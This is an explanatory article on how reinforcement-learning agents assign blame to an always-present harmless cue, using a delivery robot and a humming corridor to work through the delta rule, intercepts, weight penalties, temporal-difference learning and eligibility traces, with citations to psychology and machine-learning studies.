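# How reinforcement-learning agents come to penalise a harmless cue that is always present

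## What it means for an agent to blame a cue

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from the consequences of its own actions. The agent perceives part of its surroundings, acts, and then receives a number, the reward, which is high when things go well and low when they go badly. It tries to find a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that brings in as much reward as possible over time. A loss is a negative reward. Psychologists apply much of the same mathematics to animals, although it isn't obvious that food and electric shock belong on a single scale. The textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* also treats punishment as negative reward, but warns that this is an oversimplification.

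An agent has to predict rewards to choose well. The value of a situation is the reward the agent predicts from it, either at the next moment or summed over the future. A cue is anything the agent perceives and uses in this prediction, such as a sound, a colour, a sensor reading or a word in a text. In the simplest case, each cue has a weight, which is its contribution to the predicted reward, and the value is the sum of the weights of the cues present. The prediction error is the reward received minus the reward predicted, and the agent learns by changing its weights to make later errors smaller.

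The error is a single number, but there may be many cues to blame for it. Researchers call the general difficulty the credit assignment problem, where "credit" includes blame. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) define it as the problem of learning, from limited experience, how much an action influences an outcome. They note that feedback in most real decision problems is noisy and late and carries little information about causes. Their survey covers actions spread over time, as when a chess player loses because of a move made an hour earlier. They leave out structural credit assignment, the problem of deciding which parameters inside the learner should get the credit or blame. Blaming a cue is mostly a structural problem, because in a simple learner each cue has exactly one parameter, its weight.

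In both versions of the problem, an agent can penalise something that did not cause the loss. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment*, a master's thesis by Schubert (2022), describes tasks that demand a long run of precise actions, where one wrong step ruins the result and the usual methods then mark down all the correct steps before it as well. Blaming a cue means only this kind of marking down, in which the cue's weight falls after a loss.

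### The humming corridor

For example, a delivery robot might carry parcels along a corridor where the ventilation is always on, so it hears a hum on every trip. On 20% of trips the floor is wet, the wheels slip, and the robot receives a reward of −1. On dry trips the reward is 0. The hum is harmless because switching off the ventilation would not change how often the floor is wet or how badly the wheels slip.

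The hum is a constant cue, one that is present in every run the agent experiences. It was present in all the runs with a loss and all the runs without one, which were four times as common. The base rate is the average reward over all runs, whatever cues are present, and here it is 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 0 = −0.2 per run.

How does the robot's learning treat the hum? The standard procedure for weights of this kind is the delta rule. Psychologists know it as the Rescorla-Wagner rule, after Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, who proposed it in 1972 to explain how animals learn to expect food or shock. In words: work out one prediction error for the occasion, move the weight of every cue that was present by the same small fraction of that error, and leave the weights of absent cues alone. In symbols, let xᵢ be 1 when cue i is present and 0 when it is absent, let wᵢ be its weight, and let r be the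 reward. Then

v = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Δwᵢ = α xᵢ (r − v)

Here v is the value, r − v is the prediction error, Δwᵢ is the change in the weight, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the step.

Suppose that both weights start at 0, that α is 0.1, and that the robot's first run is a wet one, so the hum and the wet floor are both present. The robot predicts 0 + 0 = 0 and receives −1, so the error is −1. The weights of the hum and the wet floor each change by 0.1 × 1 × (−1) = −0.1, even though the water made the wheels slip and the fan only made a noise overhead.

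A wet run changes both weights equally even if they don't start at zero. Suppose the robot has already learned a weight of −0.05 for the hum and −0.6 for the wet floor. On a wet run it now predicts −0.65, the error is −0.35, and both weights fall by 0.035. The rule has a term for whether a cue was present, but none for how strongly that cue has predicted the penalty so far. (The original Rescorla-Wagner version lets a more noticeable cue change faster, which would make the two changes unequal, but because of how noticeable the cues are rather than their past record.) On a dry run the floor cue has x = 0, so its weight stays the same, while the hum's weight can change on every run. Over many runs, this makes the two weights diverge.

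*Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* gives the example of a barista who regularly gets a $1 tip from each of two customers. One day both walk in together, the barista expects $2, and only $1 arrives. The error is −1, so the delta rule lowers the barista's expectation of each customer, even though the barista lost no money. A weight falls when the outcome is worse than the summed prediction, whether or not the outcome itself is bad, and every cue that contributed to the sum shares in the correction.

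Braun (2020) states in the lecture slides *Rescorla-Wagner rule* that the underlying assumption is that any error, positive or negative, goes to all stimuli present, and "there is no room for accidents". Braun sees this as a possible biological basis for superstition. The description seems right for a single update, since the rule cannot attribute a loss to bad luck, or to something the agent failed to perceive, unless the learner has something else to assign the error to.

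### Why nobody can compute the contingency of a constant cue

To find out whether the hum matters, one can compare how often losses occur with it and without it. Contingency is the difference between the two probabilities.

ΔP = P(loss | cue present) − P(loss | cue absent)

Over 100 typical runs the robot's record looks like this:

| Condition | Runs with a loss | Runs without a loss | Share with a loss |
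|---|---|---|---|
| Floor wet | 20 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Floor dry | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Hum present | 20 | 80 | 0.2 |
| Hum absent | 0 | 0 | undefined |

For the wet floor, ΔP is 1 − 0 = 1, the largest possible value. For the hum, the first term is 0.2 and the second is 0/0, so ΔP is undefined. A ΔP of zero would be evidence that the hum makes no difference to the frequency of losses, but an undefined ΔP is no evidence either way, and it would still be undefined after another ten thousand runs in the same corridor.

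The psychologists Cheng and Novick (1992) make this point in general form in *Covariation in Natural Causal Induction*. In their model, people infer causes by computing such contrasts over a "focal set", the events they have in mind for the comparison. If a factor is present throughout the focal set, computing its contrast requires dividing by zero, so people have to use events from another set to judge whether it is a cause. Their example is a forest fire. Lightning strikes the forest only at some times, and fires are more frequent when it does, so people call it a cause. Oxygen is always present in the forest, so it has no contrast there, but educated adults know of other situations in which oxygen is missing and nothing burns, so they count it as an enabling condition. Stones in the forest do not covary with fire in any set, so people dismiss them as irrelevant.

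We have stipulated that the hum is harmless, but because it is always present, the robot's record can't show whether it contributes to losses. Turning the ventilation off for a week would settle this, provided that the robot made its usual runs and the floor was wet as often as before. The share of runs ending in a loss would still be 0.2, so ΔP, the share with the hum minus the share without it, would be 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.

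People seem to handle constant factors rather well when they explain events. Cheng and Novick (1991), in *Causes versus enabling conditions*, observe that an investigator asked why an aeroplane crashed is unlikely to answer "gravity", although there would have been no crash without it. The investigator is more likely to name a failed component or wind shear as the cause. In discussing a rival account of this tendency, Cheng and Novick note that a condition which is always present does not help anyone predict the effect. Gravity also acts on all the flights that land safely. The parallel with the hum is only partial, because gravity contributes to crashes and the hum contributes to nothing, and because verbal explanations are very different from the small weight changes of an error-driven learner. Still, the investigator leaves the constant factor out of the explanation, whereas the delta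 rule in the worked update gives it half of the total change on the first wet run.

Even when ΔP can be calculated, it can make a harmless cue look harmful. Suppose the ventilation shuts down on 20 of the 100 runs, mostly at night, when the cleaners mop less. Water is present on 18 of the 80 runs with the hum and 2 of the 20 without it, and losses occur on exactly those wet runs. ΔP for the hum is then 18/80 − 2/20 = 0.225 − 0.1 = 0.125. Losses are more common when the hum is on, even though the hum is harmless. This is a spurious correlation, an association that holds in the agent's data although the cue does not cause the outcome. A textbook example is a falling barometer before a storm. Cheng and Novick describe testing for this by computing the contrast separately for occasions when the suspected real cause (there, a drop in atmospheric pressure) is present and when it is absent. For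 the robot, the suspected cause is water. Among wet runs, all 18 with the hum and both without it end in a loss, so the contrast is zero. It is also zero among dry runs, so the hum makes no difference to losses once water is held constant.

That test requires a record of the floor and some runs without the hum. If the hum is strictly constant, there are no such runs. Because it never varies, it has no correlation with anything, so the term "spurious correlation" fits it only loosely.

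### Two ways for a weight to be wrong

Now remove the robot's water sensor, so that the hum is the only cue it has. Under the delta rule a weight stops drifting, on average, once the errors made in the cue's presence cancel out. Braun derives where this happens for a single cue:

w = ⟨r x⟩ / ⟨x²⟩

The angle brackets stand for averages over many occasions. Because x is either 0 or 1, the expression is the average reward on occasions when the cue is present. The hum is present on every occasion, so the denominator is 1, the numerator is −0.2, and the weight settles around −0.2.

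That weight correctly predicts the average reward where the robot hears the hum, but it is wrong as a measure of the hum's effect. The robot loses 0.2 per run on average there, and with no other cue to go by, no other constant forecast would have a smaller squared error. If the hum caused that loss, silencing the ventilation would raise the average reward from −0.2 to 0, but the average would stay at −0.2 because there would still be wet floors.

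A weight can also predict wrongly, depending on which other cues enter the sum. If the robot has its water sensor back, a weight of −0.2 on the hum yields a forecast of −0.2 on dry runs, which carry no penalty. The weights that predict perfectly are 0 for the hum and −1 for the wet floor. Braun gives a similar example with rewards. One stimulus always brings a reward of 1. A second, independent of the first, goes with reward a quarter of the time, but only because the first happens to be present on those occasions. The long-run weights are 1 and 0. So the delta rule can bring a harmless cue's weight to zero, at least when the agent also observes the cue responsible for the outcome and the two cues occur independently.

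Many learners also have an intercept, or bias unit, which is a constant term with its own weight. It can hold the base rate, leaving the cues to account for departures from it. In the robot without a water sensor, the −0.2 would naturally go on the intercept. But the intercept and the hum both have an input that is always 1, so the data determine only the sum of their weights. Putting −0.2 on the intercept and 0 on the hum gives the same forecasts as 0 and −0.2, or −0.1 on each. Braun describes the same problem with two stimuli that always occur together, where the equations for the long-run weights have no unique solution. A causal reading would treat these splits as very different accounts of the hum, but the robot's rewards give no basis for choosing between them.

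The mathematics supports only the predictive reading. *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* derives the delta rule as gradient descent on the squared prediction error (r − v)². Each update takes a small step in the direction that reduces the error, and the formula contains no term for causes. Braun instead presents the rule as a causal heuristic, in which the learner assumes that stimuli and rewards are causally related and that the stimuli consistently associated with a reward are its proximate causes. That may well describe how animals and people interpret their expectations, but the causal assumption is an addition to the formula, and it fails in the case of the hum.

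The gap between value and influence also appears beyond constant cues and simple learners. Pignatelli and colleagues say that value is the usual proxy for an action's influence, and that the field does not clearly distinguish general measures of influence from credit itself. In their toy problem, an agent makes a series of choices, but the first alone decides whether it gets a reward of 1 or 0. After a good first choice, every later action correctly gets a high value because reward follows, even though none of those actions affects the reward.

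The distinction starts to matter when the robot can choose between routes. If both corridors hum, a weight of −0.2 on the hum lowers the value of each by the same amount, so the robot's choice doesn't change. If one corridor is quiet but wet just as often, the weight makes the robot favour it, because the robot predicts a loss of 0 there, though it still loses 0.2 per run.

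## How a shared prediction error gives a harmless cue a negative weight

The robot in the humming corridor now has its water sensor back, and both weights start at 0. To predict how the weights change over hundreds of runs, we need their average change per run.

Call the hum's weight h and the wet floor's weight f. On a wet run the robot predicts h + f and receives −1, so the error is −1 − h − f. On a dry run it predicts h and receives 0, so the error is −h. Wet runs make up 20% of the total and the learning rate is 0.1, which gives

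average Δh = 0.1 × [0.2(−1 − h − f) + 0.8(−h)] = −0.1(h + 0.2f + 0.2)

average Δf = 0.1 × 0.2(−1 − h − f) = −0.02(1 + h + f)

From zero, both weights fall by 0.02 on the first run. Repeating the calculation gives this path:

| After run | Hum | Wet floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| 21 | −0.14 | −0.31 |
| 50 | −0.10 | −0.56 |
| 100 | −0.05 | −0.80 |
| 200 | −0.01 | −0.96 |

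The hum's weight reaches its lowest point near run 21 and then rises back to 0, while the floor's weight keeps falling towards −1. The hum's weight turns when the bracket in the first equation is zero, which happens when h = −0.2(1 + f). The right-hand side is the part of the average loss that the floor's weight does not yet account for. It starts at −0.2 and has risen to about −0.14 by run 21, when the hum's weight equals it. After that it keeps rising towards 0, and the hum's weight rises with it.

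The same balance is visible in single runs. Around run 21, a wet run produces an error of about −0.55 and lowers the hum's weight by 0.055, while a dry run produces an error of +0.14 and raises it by 0.014. With four dry runs for every wet one, the increases and decreases nearly cancel.

These figures are averages over many robots, each with its own random sequence of floors. The averages are exact because the rule is linear and the floor on one run does not depend on earlier runs. A single robot's weights fluctuate much more. For example, three wet runs in a row at the start would take both weights to −0.244. But every robot of this kind ends up with weights of 0 and −1, because these predict every run perfectly and leave no error to learn from.

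The hum's weight becomes negative for a time because the robot learns about both cues at once. A robot that had already learned a floor weight of −1 in a silent building would make no errors in the humming one, and the hum's weight would stay at 0. This is how the rule accounts for blocking, the finding that a cue which already predicts an outcome can limit what an animal learns about a second cue. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, a review of the neuroscience, explains blocking by the smaller prediction error left over for the new cue. If the hum is faint, and so has a learning rate of 0.05 instead of 0.1, its weight reaches a somewhat less negative minimum of about −0.11, and reaches it later, near run 32.

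The same arithmetic applies to artificial learners. Luzardo, Alonso and Mondragón (2017) point out in *A Rescorla-Wagner drift-diffusion model of conditioning and timing* that the equation is called the Widrow-Hoff or least-mean-squares rule in the neural-network literature. Any learner that adds up weighted inputs and corrects the weights by this rule will follow the path in the table if it has the robot's experience.

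### Blame that more experience does not remove

The hum's weight recovers only if the robot can sense the water. Without a water sensor, the average change in the weight per run is −0.1(h + 0.2), so starting from zero, the average weight after n runs is −0.2(1 − 0.9ⁿ). This average reaches −0.18 by run 21, when the weight was lowest for the robot with a sensor, and then settles at −0.2. There, each wet run lowers the weight by 0.08 and each dry run raises it by 0.02, so one wet run and four dry runs cancel out. A single robot's weight keeps fluctuating because the robot can't tell which floors are wet. With a fixed learning rate of 0.1, it varies around −0.2 with a standard deviation of about 0.09.

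A poor sensor gives an intermediate result. Suppose it misses half of the wet floors at random and never raises a false alarm. Among runs without a signal, one in nine has a wet floor, so the average reward on those runs is −0.11. The hum's weight settles at −0.11, and the sensor signal's weight settles at −0.89. The hum's weight therefore reflects the average loss that the robot can't attribute to anything else it perceives.

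Blame can last even when the robot perceives the cause perfectly. Designers often add a charge for large weights, to stop a learner from fitting noise. In ridge regression, which is the commonest version, the learner minimises the average squared error plus a penalty times the sum of the squared weights. With a penalty of 0.1, the weights come to rest where

1.1h + 0.2f = −0.2

0.2h + 0.3f = −0.2

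The ridge solution is h ≈ −0.07 and f ≈ −0.62. The accurate weights, 0 and −1, give no prediction error but have a weight penalty of 0.1 × 1² = 0.1. The ridge solution makes small errors on every run, but its total loss is only about 0.062, so it is better under the learner's objective.

The hum gets a negative weight because the penalty pulls the floor's weight towards zero, which leaves a shortfall in the prediction on every wet run. A small negative weight on the hum makes up part of that shortfall and adds little to the penalty, which grows with the square of the weight. It also makes the prediction on dry runs slightly too negative. A penalty of 0.01 would leave the hum's weight at only about −0.01 and the floor's at −0.94. More runs don't remove this effect as long as the designer sets the penalty against the average error. If the designer instead fixes the penalty and adds up the errors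 over a growing record, the penalty's influence fades, and the hum's weight approaches 0 and the floor's approaches −1.

### Constant inputs share one sum

Adding an intercept is the obvious remedy, but if the hum is strictly constant, the rewards determine only the sum of the intercept's weight and the hum's weight. How the delta rule splits that sum between them depends on its learning history.

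The reason is easy to follow. Call the intercept's weight b, and let αₕ and α_b be the two learning rates. Every error changes the hum's weight by αₕ times the error and the intercept by α_b times the same error, so the two changes always stand in the ratio αₕ to α_b. If the weights begin at h₀ and b₀ and their sum settles at S, then

final h = h₀ + [αₕ / (αₕ + α_b)] × (S − h₀ − b₀)

In the robot without a water sensor, S is −0.2. If the hum and the intercept both start at zero and have equal learning rates, each ends at −0.1. If the hum's rate is five times the intercept's, the hum ends at about −0.17 and the intercept at about −0.03. Several constant cues divide the sum in the same way. With no intercept, ten cues that start at zero and have equal rates would each end at −0.02, but their total would still be −0.2.

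Starting values can even leave the hum with a negative weight after the forecasts become perfect. Suppose the robot spends its first months without a water sensor or an intercept, so that the hum's weight settles at −0.2. Its owners then fit a sensor and also add an intercept that starts at 0. The sum S should now be 0, because the floor's weight can account for every loss. Both constant weights rise by the same amount until their sum reaches 0, which leaves the hum's weight at −0.1, the intercept at +0.1 and the floor's weight at −1. Further runs in that corridor can't change these weights, because they produce no error. If the owners had fitted only the sensor, the hum's weight would have returned to 0.

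A weight penalty does determine how the sum is split between the hum and the intercept, but the split reflects the designer's preference, not evidence about the hum. If the designer penalises both weights equally, each is half the sum. Designers usually leave the intercept out of the penalty. In the ridge example, this would give weights of about −0.08 for the intercept, −0.62 for the floor, and exactly 0 for the hum.

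### A few silent runs make the difference

If the ventilation is sometimes off, an intercept can bring the hum's weight to 0. Suppose that, for the robot without a water sensor, the hum is present on 90% of runs and the floor is wet on 20% of runs whether or not the hum is there. Without an intercept, the robot always predicts 0 on silent runs, so those runs can't correct the hum's weight, which still settles at −0.2. With an intercept b and a hum weight h, the robot predicts b on silent runs and b + h on humming runs. The average reward is −0.2 on both kinds of run, so the predictions match the averages only when b = −0.2 and h = 0.

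The hum's weight returns to zero slowly. If both weights start at zero and both learning rates are 0.1, the hum's weight first falls to about −0.09 near run 19, because the hum and the intercept are almost always present together and share nearly every error. It is still −0.06 at run 100, and after the low point it takes about 140 runs to halve. If the hum is present on 99% of runs, halving takes about 1,400 runs. If the hum is present on every run, its weight never shrinks, and both weights stay at −0.1.

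Barberia, Vadillo and Rodríguez-Ferreiro (2019), in *Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training*, simulated almost the same situation with gains in place of losses. Their harmless cue was an imaginary drug that 36 of every 48 patients took. Three quarters of the patients recovered, whether or not they took it. The Rescorla-Wagner model includes a contextual cue, present on every trial, which serves as the intercept. Averaged over 2,000 simulated learners, the drug's weight rose sharply in the first trials and then fell slowly towards zero. People did not show this decline. Students who had seen 288 patients gave the useless drug about the same effectiveness rating as students who had seen 48, so the later part of the simulated curve may not describe human beliefs well.

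The same authors note that the weight of a cue that competes with a constant context approaches its contingency, ΔP. So when the robot can't see the cause, an intercept brings the hum's weight to 0 only if the hum's presence is unrelated to that cause. In the earlier example, where the ventilation mostly stopped at night, when the floors were drier, a robot with an intercept and no water sensor would settle on weights of −0.1 for the intercept and −0.125 for the hum.

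### When the weight changes what the robot does

As with the two humming corridors, a wrong hum weight of any size cancels out when the robot compares actions under the same hum, such as keeping to the left or right side of a corridor, if both actions share that weight. But many reinforcement-learning programs keep a separate set of weights for each action. The hum then has one weight for going left and another for going right, and each changes only on runs in which the robot took that action, so the hum acts as an intercept for each action. If the left side is wet more often and the robot can't see the water, the left-hand weight will be lower, and the robot will correctly prefer the right side. Calling this a "hum" weight is misleading, because the difference between the two weights comes from the water.

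The cancellation also fails when one of the options is to leave. Suppose each delivery earns a fixed fee of 0.1, which the robot adds to its forecast without learning it, and the robot can instead stay at a silent dock and earn 0. The floor is dry and the robot's sensor works, so a delivery is worth 0.1. At run 21 the robot predicts 0.1 − 0.14 = −0.04 and stays at the dock. If it kept making deliveries, at run 100 it would predict 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05 and go. But a robot that stays at the dock from run 21 onwards never gets the dry runs that would correct its prediction, so avoidance can preserve a false value. The ridge robot would accept a fee of 0.1, but at 0.05 it would permanently refuse dry deliveries because its hum weight of −0.07 does not recover.

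The robot without a water sensor also refuses a fee of 0.1, since it predicts 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1. Refusing is correct for this robot, because it can't tell whether the floor is wet, and deliveries at that fee lose 0.1 on average.

Leaving early is a milder form of leaving. *RL Solutions Chap3*, a set of worked answers to textbook exercises, shows what happens when someone adds a constant C to every reward in a task with a definite end. The total over T steps changes by T × C, so the constant matters as soon as the agent can influence T. The answer has in mind an agent that would rather stay in a maze than get out. A negative constant has the opposite effect. If the ridge robot scores a route by adding up its forecasts for each stretch of humming corridor, a weight of −0.07 takes 0.21 off a route of three stretches and 0.70 off a route of ten, even if both are completely dry. (An agent that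 discounts future rewards, counting later ones for less, needs a different sum.)

The robot with the late intercept had weights of −0.1 for the hum, +0.1 for the intercept and −1 for a wet floor, and its predictions were perfect while the hum was present. When the ventilation is off and the hum stops, it predicts +0.1 on dry floors and −0.9 on wet ones. Both predictions are too optimistic by 0.1, an error that its earlier record gave no sign of. If the silence lasts long enough, the intercept returns to 0, while the hum's weight stays at −0.1 because an absent cue isn't updated. When the hum comes back, the two weights share the new error equally and end at −0.05 for the hum and +0.05 for the intercept. Each long silence followed by a long return of the hum halves the false weight, so a few interruptions reduce it more than years of uninterrupted humming would.

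Moving the robot to a silent building has the same effect as switching off the fan. An intercept of c and a hum weight of −c cancel out whenever the hum is present, so forecasts in the old building are the same for any number c. In the new building, the forecast for a dry floor is c, which the old building's data do not constrain.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a much more general result of this kind. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers a reward function from data such as an expert's behaviour. Some kinds of data cannot distinguish between reward functions that give each action the same average reward but divide it differently among the states that may follow. Two such functions can be indistinguishable in the training environment and yet differ by any amount in the average reward they give every action whose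 consequences are different in the new environment. The theorem is about inferred rewards and does not involve a hum. The robot's case is similar but simpler, because only one number is unknown and a few silent runs would be enough to find it.

### What carries over to neural networks

The learner described so far adds up a handful of weights. A neural network passes its inputs through several layers, so a single cue's influence depends on more than one number. Three studies are relevant to whether constant inputs still gain weight in such networks. In all three, researchers trained networks to match known targets. None of the studies involves reinforcement learning or losses in the robot's sense.

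The optimal constant solution is the best answer a learner can give if it ignores its input. For squared error, it is the average target, which for the robot would be −0.2. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* that, under certain symmetry conditions on the data, linear networks with bias terms move towards this answer before they learn to tell inputs apart. They found the same early phase in image-recognising networks, and in people who spent three days learning which plants grow on which planets.

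In their proof, Rubruck and colleagues rewrite the bias term as an extra input that is 1 on every example, just like the hum. The constant direction in the data then has the strongest statistical link to the targets, and gradient descent learns strong directions fastest. An input cue that is always present can therefore act as a bias term. One of their experiments comes close to testing this. They trained an image network without bias terms on handwritten digits, which look much alike, and the early constant phase still appeared. It disappeared when they placed each class of digit in its own part of a larger image, so that the classes had nothing in common. The robot's early dip is a small, linear version of this effect, though they did not measure how much of the constant answer the network stored in shared features when a bias term was also available.

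Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) measured such a division in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a network that researchers use to interpret another network. It rebuilds the other network's internal activity as a sum of many learned features, only a few of them active at a time, plus a bias. In some models, a few dimensions of this activity have large values that hardly change between inputs. The bias should account for this constant component, much as the robot's intercept should account for the base rate.

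The features began absorbing the constant component before the bias did. In experiments with artificial data, the bias absorbed this component more slowly when it was larger relative to the variation around it. At a ratio of 5 or below, the bias had absorbed about 99% of it within roughly 200,000 training steps. At a ratio of about 20, the bias had absorbed about 90% after two million steps, and at 30 or more, only 50 to 70%. In three real models, including the protein-structure model AlphaFold3, the bias had absorbed less than 0.3% after 100,000 steps.

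The paper gives two reasons why the features account for the constant component before the bias does. First, the error signal for a feature's weight is multiplied by the size of the input, so a large constant input produces large changes, while the bias gets no such multiplier. An optimiser that moved every parameter by the same amount did not remove the difference, because a small change in a weight still has a large effect when the input is large. Second, once the features have accounted for the constant component, little error remains to move the bias. The bias reached about 99% within some 120,000 steps when the features were frozen, but only about 87% after a million steps when the features were learning too.

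The delta rule contains both mechanisms. Suppose the robot has no water sensor, its hum input is a loudness reading of 3 instead of 1, and the hum's weight and the intercept start at zero with equal learning rates. An error changes the hum's weight three times as much as it changes the intercept, and the forecast multiplies that weight by 3 again, so the hum's contribution changes nine times as fast as the intercept's. The hum ends up contributing −0.18 to the forecast and the intercept −0.02. A loud constant cue therefore accounts for most of the base rate, even though the designer included an intercept to represent it.

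Simon and colleagues tested starting the bias at the centre of the data as a remedy. They wanted fewer features that never activate, since these are useless for interpretation. In ESM3, a protein model, centring cut the share of such features at the start of training from 83% to near zero. The equivalent for the robot would be to start its intercept at −0.2. The errors would then average zero from the first run, and the hum's weight would stay at 0 on average. However, someone would have to know the base rate beforehand to set the intercept.

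The third study concerns a cue that varies. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026), LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that a network can learn a misleading cue first and then fail to learn the real rule. The real rule is exclusive-or (XOR), in which the answer depends on whether two inputs agree, and neither input alone carries any information about it. The misleading cue is a third input that matches the correct answer on most examples but has no part in the rule. The network has two layers and is trained with stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each small batch of examples.

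The third input is useful on its own, so its weight gets a head start and then grows exponentially. By the end of this first phase, the network's answers depend almost entirely on the shortcut. In the second phase, its answers on most examples are confident and correct, which leaves hardly any error, so the inputs that carry the real rule receive almost no correction. A weaker form of this happens in the robot. At run 21 the error on a wet run is −0.55, but it would be −0.69 if the hum's weight were 0, so the hum's weight modestly slows learning about the floor. In the XOR network, learning of the real rule is suppressed exponentially. With about as much data as would normally be enough to learn XOR, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut agrees with the answer and 0% on examples where it doesn't.

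The theorem requires an extreme correlation, in which the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, the network learns the real rule when the share of exceptions is fixed and large enough, although it keeps the shortcut in a separate group of units. In their simplified model of a single unit, the real rule grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) ln[(1 − λ)/λ], where λ is the share of exceptions. This rate is about 0.40 when 10% of examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are.

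The shortcut in the proof is more like a near-constant hum than a constant one. In both cases, a small minority of examples has to correct what was learned from the majority, and the correction slows as that minority shrinks. The proof does not carry over to a constant hum, because the shortcut gains weight by varying with the answer, and an input that never varied could not help tell one answer from another.

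## What a constant signal does when values predict future reward

So far the robot in the humming corridor has predicted one reward at a time. Many reinforcement-learning agents instead predict all future reward, which can make the weight of a constant cue a hundred times larger. Suppose the robot now makes runs continuously, with each run counting as one step. The floor has a 20% chance of being wet on each step, regardless of the step before, so the average reward is still −0.2 per step.

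An endless series of losses has no finite total, so the agent discounts later ones. It multiplies a reward by γ once for every step of delay, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. At γ = 0.9, a loss ten steps away counts for 35% of its size, and at γ = 0.99 it counts for 90%.

Temporal-difference (TD) learning lets the agent learn this discounted sum without waiting for the whole future to arrive. After each step, the agent compares its earlier prediction with the reward it received plus the discounted prediction for the situation it is now in:

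δ = r + γv′ − v

Here v is the prediction before the step, v′ is the prediction after it, and δ is the TD error. The weights then change as in the delta rule, with δ in place of r − v.

If the robot has no water sensor, the hum is its only cue, and v and v′ both equal the hum's weight h. The error is then r − (1 − γ)h, which averages zero when

h = average reward / (1 − γ)

If the weights start at 0 and the learning rate α is 0.1, the average path looks like this. The time constant, 1/[α(1 − γ)], is the number of steps the remaining gap takes to shrink to about 37% of its size.

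| γ | Final weight | Time constant (steps) | Weight after 100 steps | Weight after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | 10 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 0.9 | −2 | 100 | −1.27 | −2.00 |
| 0.99 | −20 | 1,000 | −1.90 | −12.65 |

The last row is slow because the agent corrects one prediction using another that is wrong by almost the same amount. At γ = 0.99, a weight of 0 is 20 too high, but the average error it learns from is only −0.2, or 1% of that gap.

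Even with a perfect water sensor, the hum's weight stays negative, whereas it returned to 0 when the robot predicted only the next reward. The floor's weight settles at −1, which accounts for the loss on the current step. The hum's weight settles at −0.2γ/(1 − γ), which is −1.8 at γ = 0.9 and −19.8 at γ = 0.99. Whether the current floor is wet doesn't help predict whether later floors will be, so the expected later losses are the same at every step, and only the weight of the constant hum can account for them.

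### The offset that every state shares

At γ = 0.99 the robot with a sensor values a wet step at −20.8 and a dry one at −19.8, and both values include the same −20. Naik, Wan and colleagues explain this in *Reward Centering* (2024), using a decomposition from David Blackwell (1962). If a task never ends and its long-run average reward doesn't depend on the starting point, each state's value is the average reward divided by (1 − γ), plus a part specific to that state. As γ approaches 1, the shared part grows without limit while the specific part changes little.

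Their example is a loop of three states, A, B and C, with a reward of 3 for moving from A to B and nothing for the other two moves, so the average reward is 1 per move. At γ = 0.8, the values of A, B and C are 6.15, 3.93 and 4.92. At γ = 0.99, they are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. Subtracting the shared 100 from these leaves 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01.

The shared offset does not affect which action is best. But an agent that keeps a separate value for each state has to learn the offset separately for each one, and Naik and colleagues point out that small errors in a large offset can hide the differences that matter. With a constant cue, the agent can hold nearly all of the offset in a single weight. If the robot has both a hum and an intercept, their weights divide the offset according to their learning rates and starting values, as with one-step predictions.

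Even with this shortcut, learning the offset takes a long time. In *Fast and Robust Convergence Rate for TD(0) with Linear Function Approximation*, Kobeissi and Berthier (2026) prove an upper limit on the squared prediction error of TD(0), the basic form of TD learning used here, for an agent whose policy is fixed. The part of this limit that comes from the starting weights grows roughly as 1/(1 − γ)⁴, partly because the correct weights grow as 1/(1 − γ). Giving the constant input its own, much higher learning rate reduces the growth to 1/(1 − γ)², if the environment does not stay in one region of its states for too long.

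In their simulation with 1,000 states and γ = 0.99, that higher rate was 25. A rate this large works because only 1% of any shortfall appears in the average error, and because the method averages the weights over all steps. Standard TD(0) did significantly worse. For the robot, the result depends heavily on which constant input gets the high rate. If the intercept has a rate of 25 and the hum keeps 0.1, the hum ends up with about −0.08 of the −20. If the hum gets the high rate instead, it ends up with nearly all of the −20.

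### Traces give a constant cue more of each error

TD(0) changes only the weights of cues present at the start of the step. This is a drawback when a cue precedes the loss by several steps, as a warning sign might. An eligibility trace is a fading record of recent cues that lets the agent change their weights too. With z for the trace and λ for a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly it fades, the usual, accumulating version is

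zᵢ ← γλzᵢ + xᵢ

Δwᵢ = αδzᵢ

A cue that appears once gets a trace of 1, which then shrinks by the factor γλ at every step. A constant cue adds 1 at every step, so its trace rises towards 1/(1 − γλ). At γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9 that limit is about 9.2, and the trace gets halfway there in six steps.

Suppose that both weights are 0 and the floor has been dry for a long time. On the first wet step, the error is −1. The floor's weight falls by 0.1 and the hum's by 0.92, although both cues were equally present when the wheels slipped. Once wet floors recur at their usual rate, the floor's trace averages about 2.6 on a wet step, so the hum's change is only about three and a half times as large.

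A replacing trace resets to 1 whenever its cue is present, instead of adding to its previous value. The hum's trace therefore stays at 1, and both weights fall by 0.1 on that first wet step. The hum's weight still falls by more than that of any cue last present several steps earlier.

For the robot without a water sensor, at γ = 0.99, an accumulating trace at its limit shortens the weight's time constant from 1,000 steps to 109, while a replacing trace leaves it at 1,000. The accumulating trace also makes the weight noisier, with a standard deviation of about 2.7 around its average, compared with 0.9 for the replacing trace.

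The hum's weight settles at −20 with either trace or with none. With the sensor, the weights settle at −19.8 for the hum and −1 for the floor, also regardless of the trace, because at those weights the expected error is zero after any history. So in this corridor, accumulating traces make the hum's weight fall sooner but not further. If the cues can't represent the true values, λ can also change where the weights settle.

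### Subtracting the average reward

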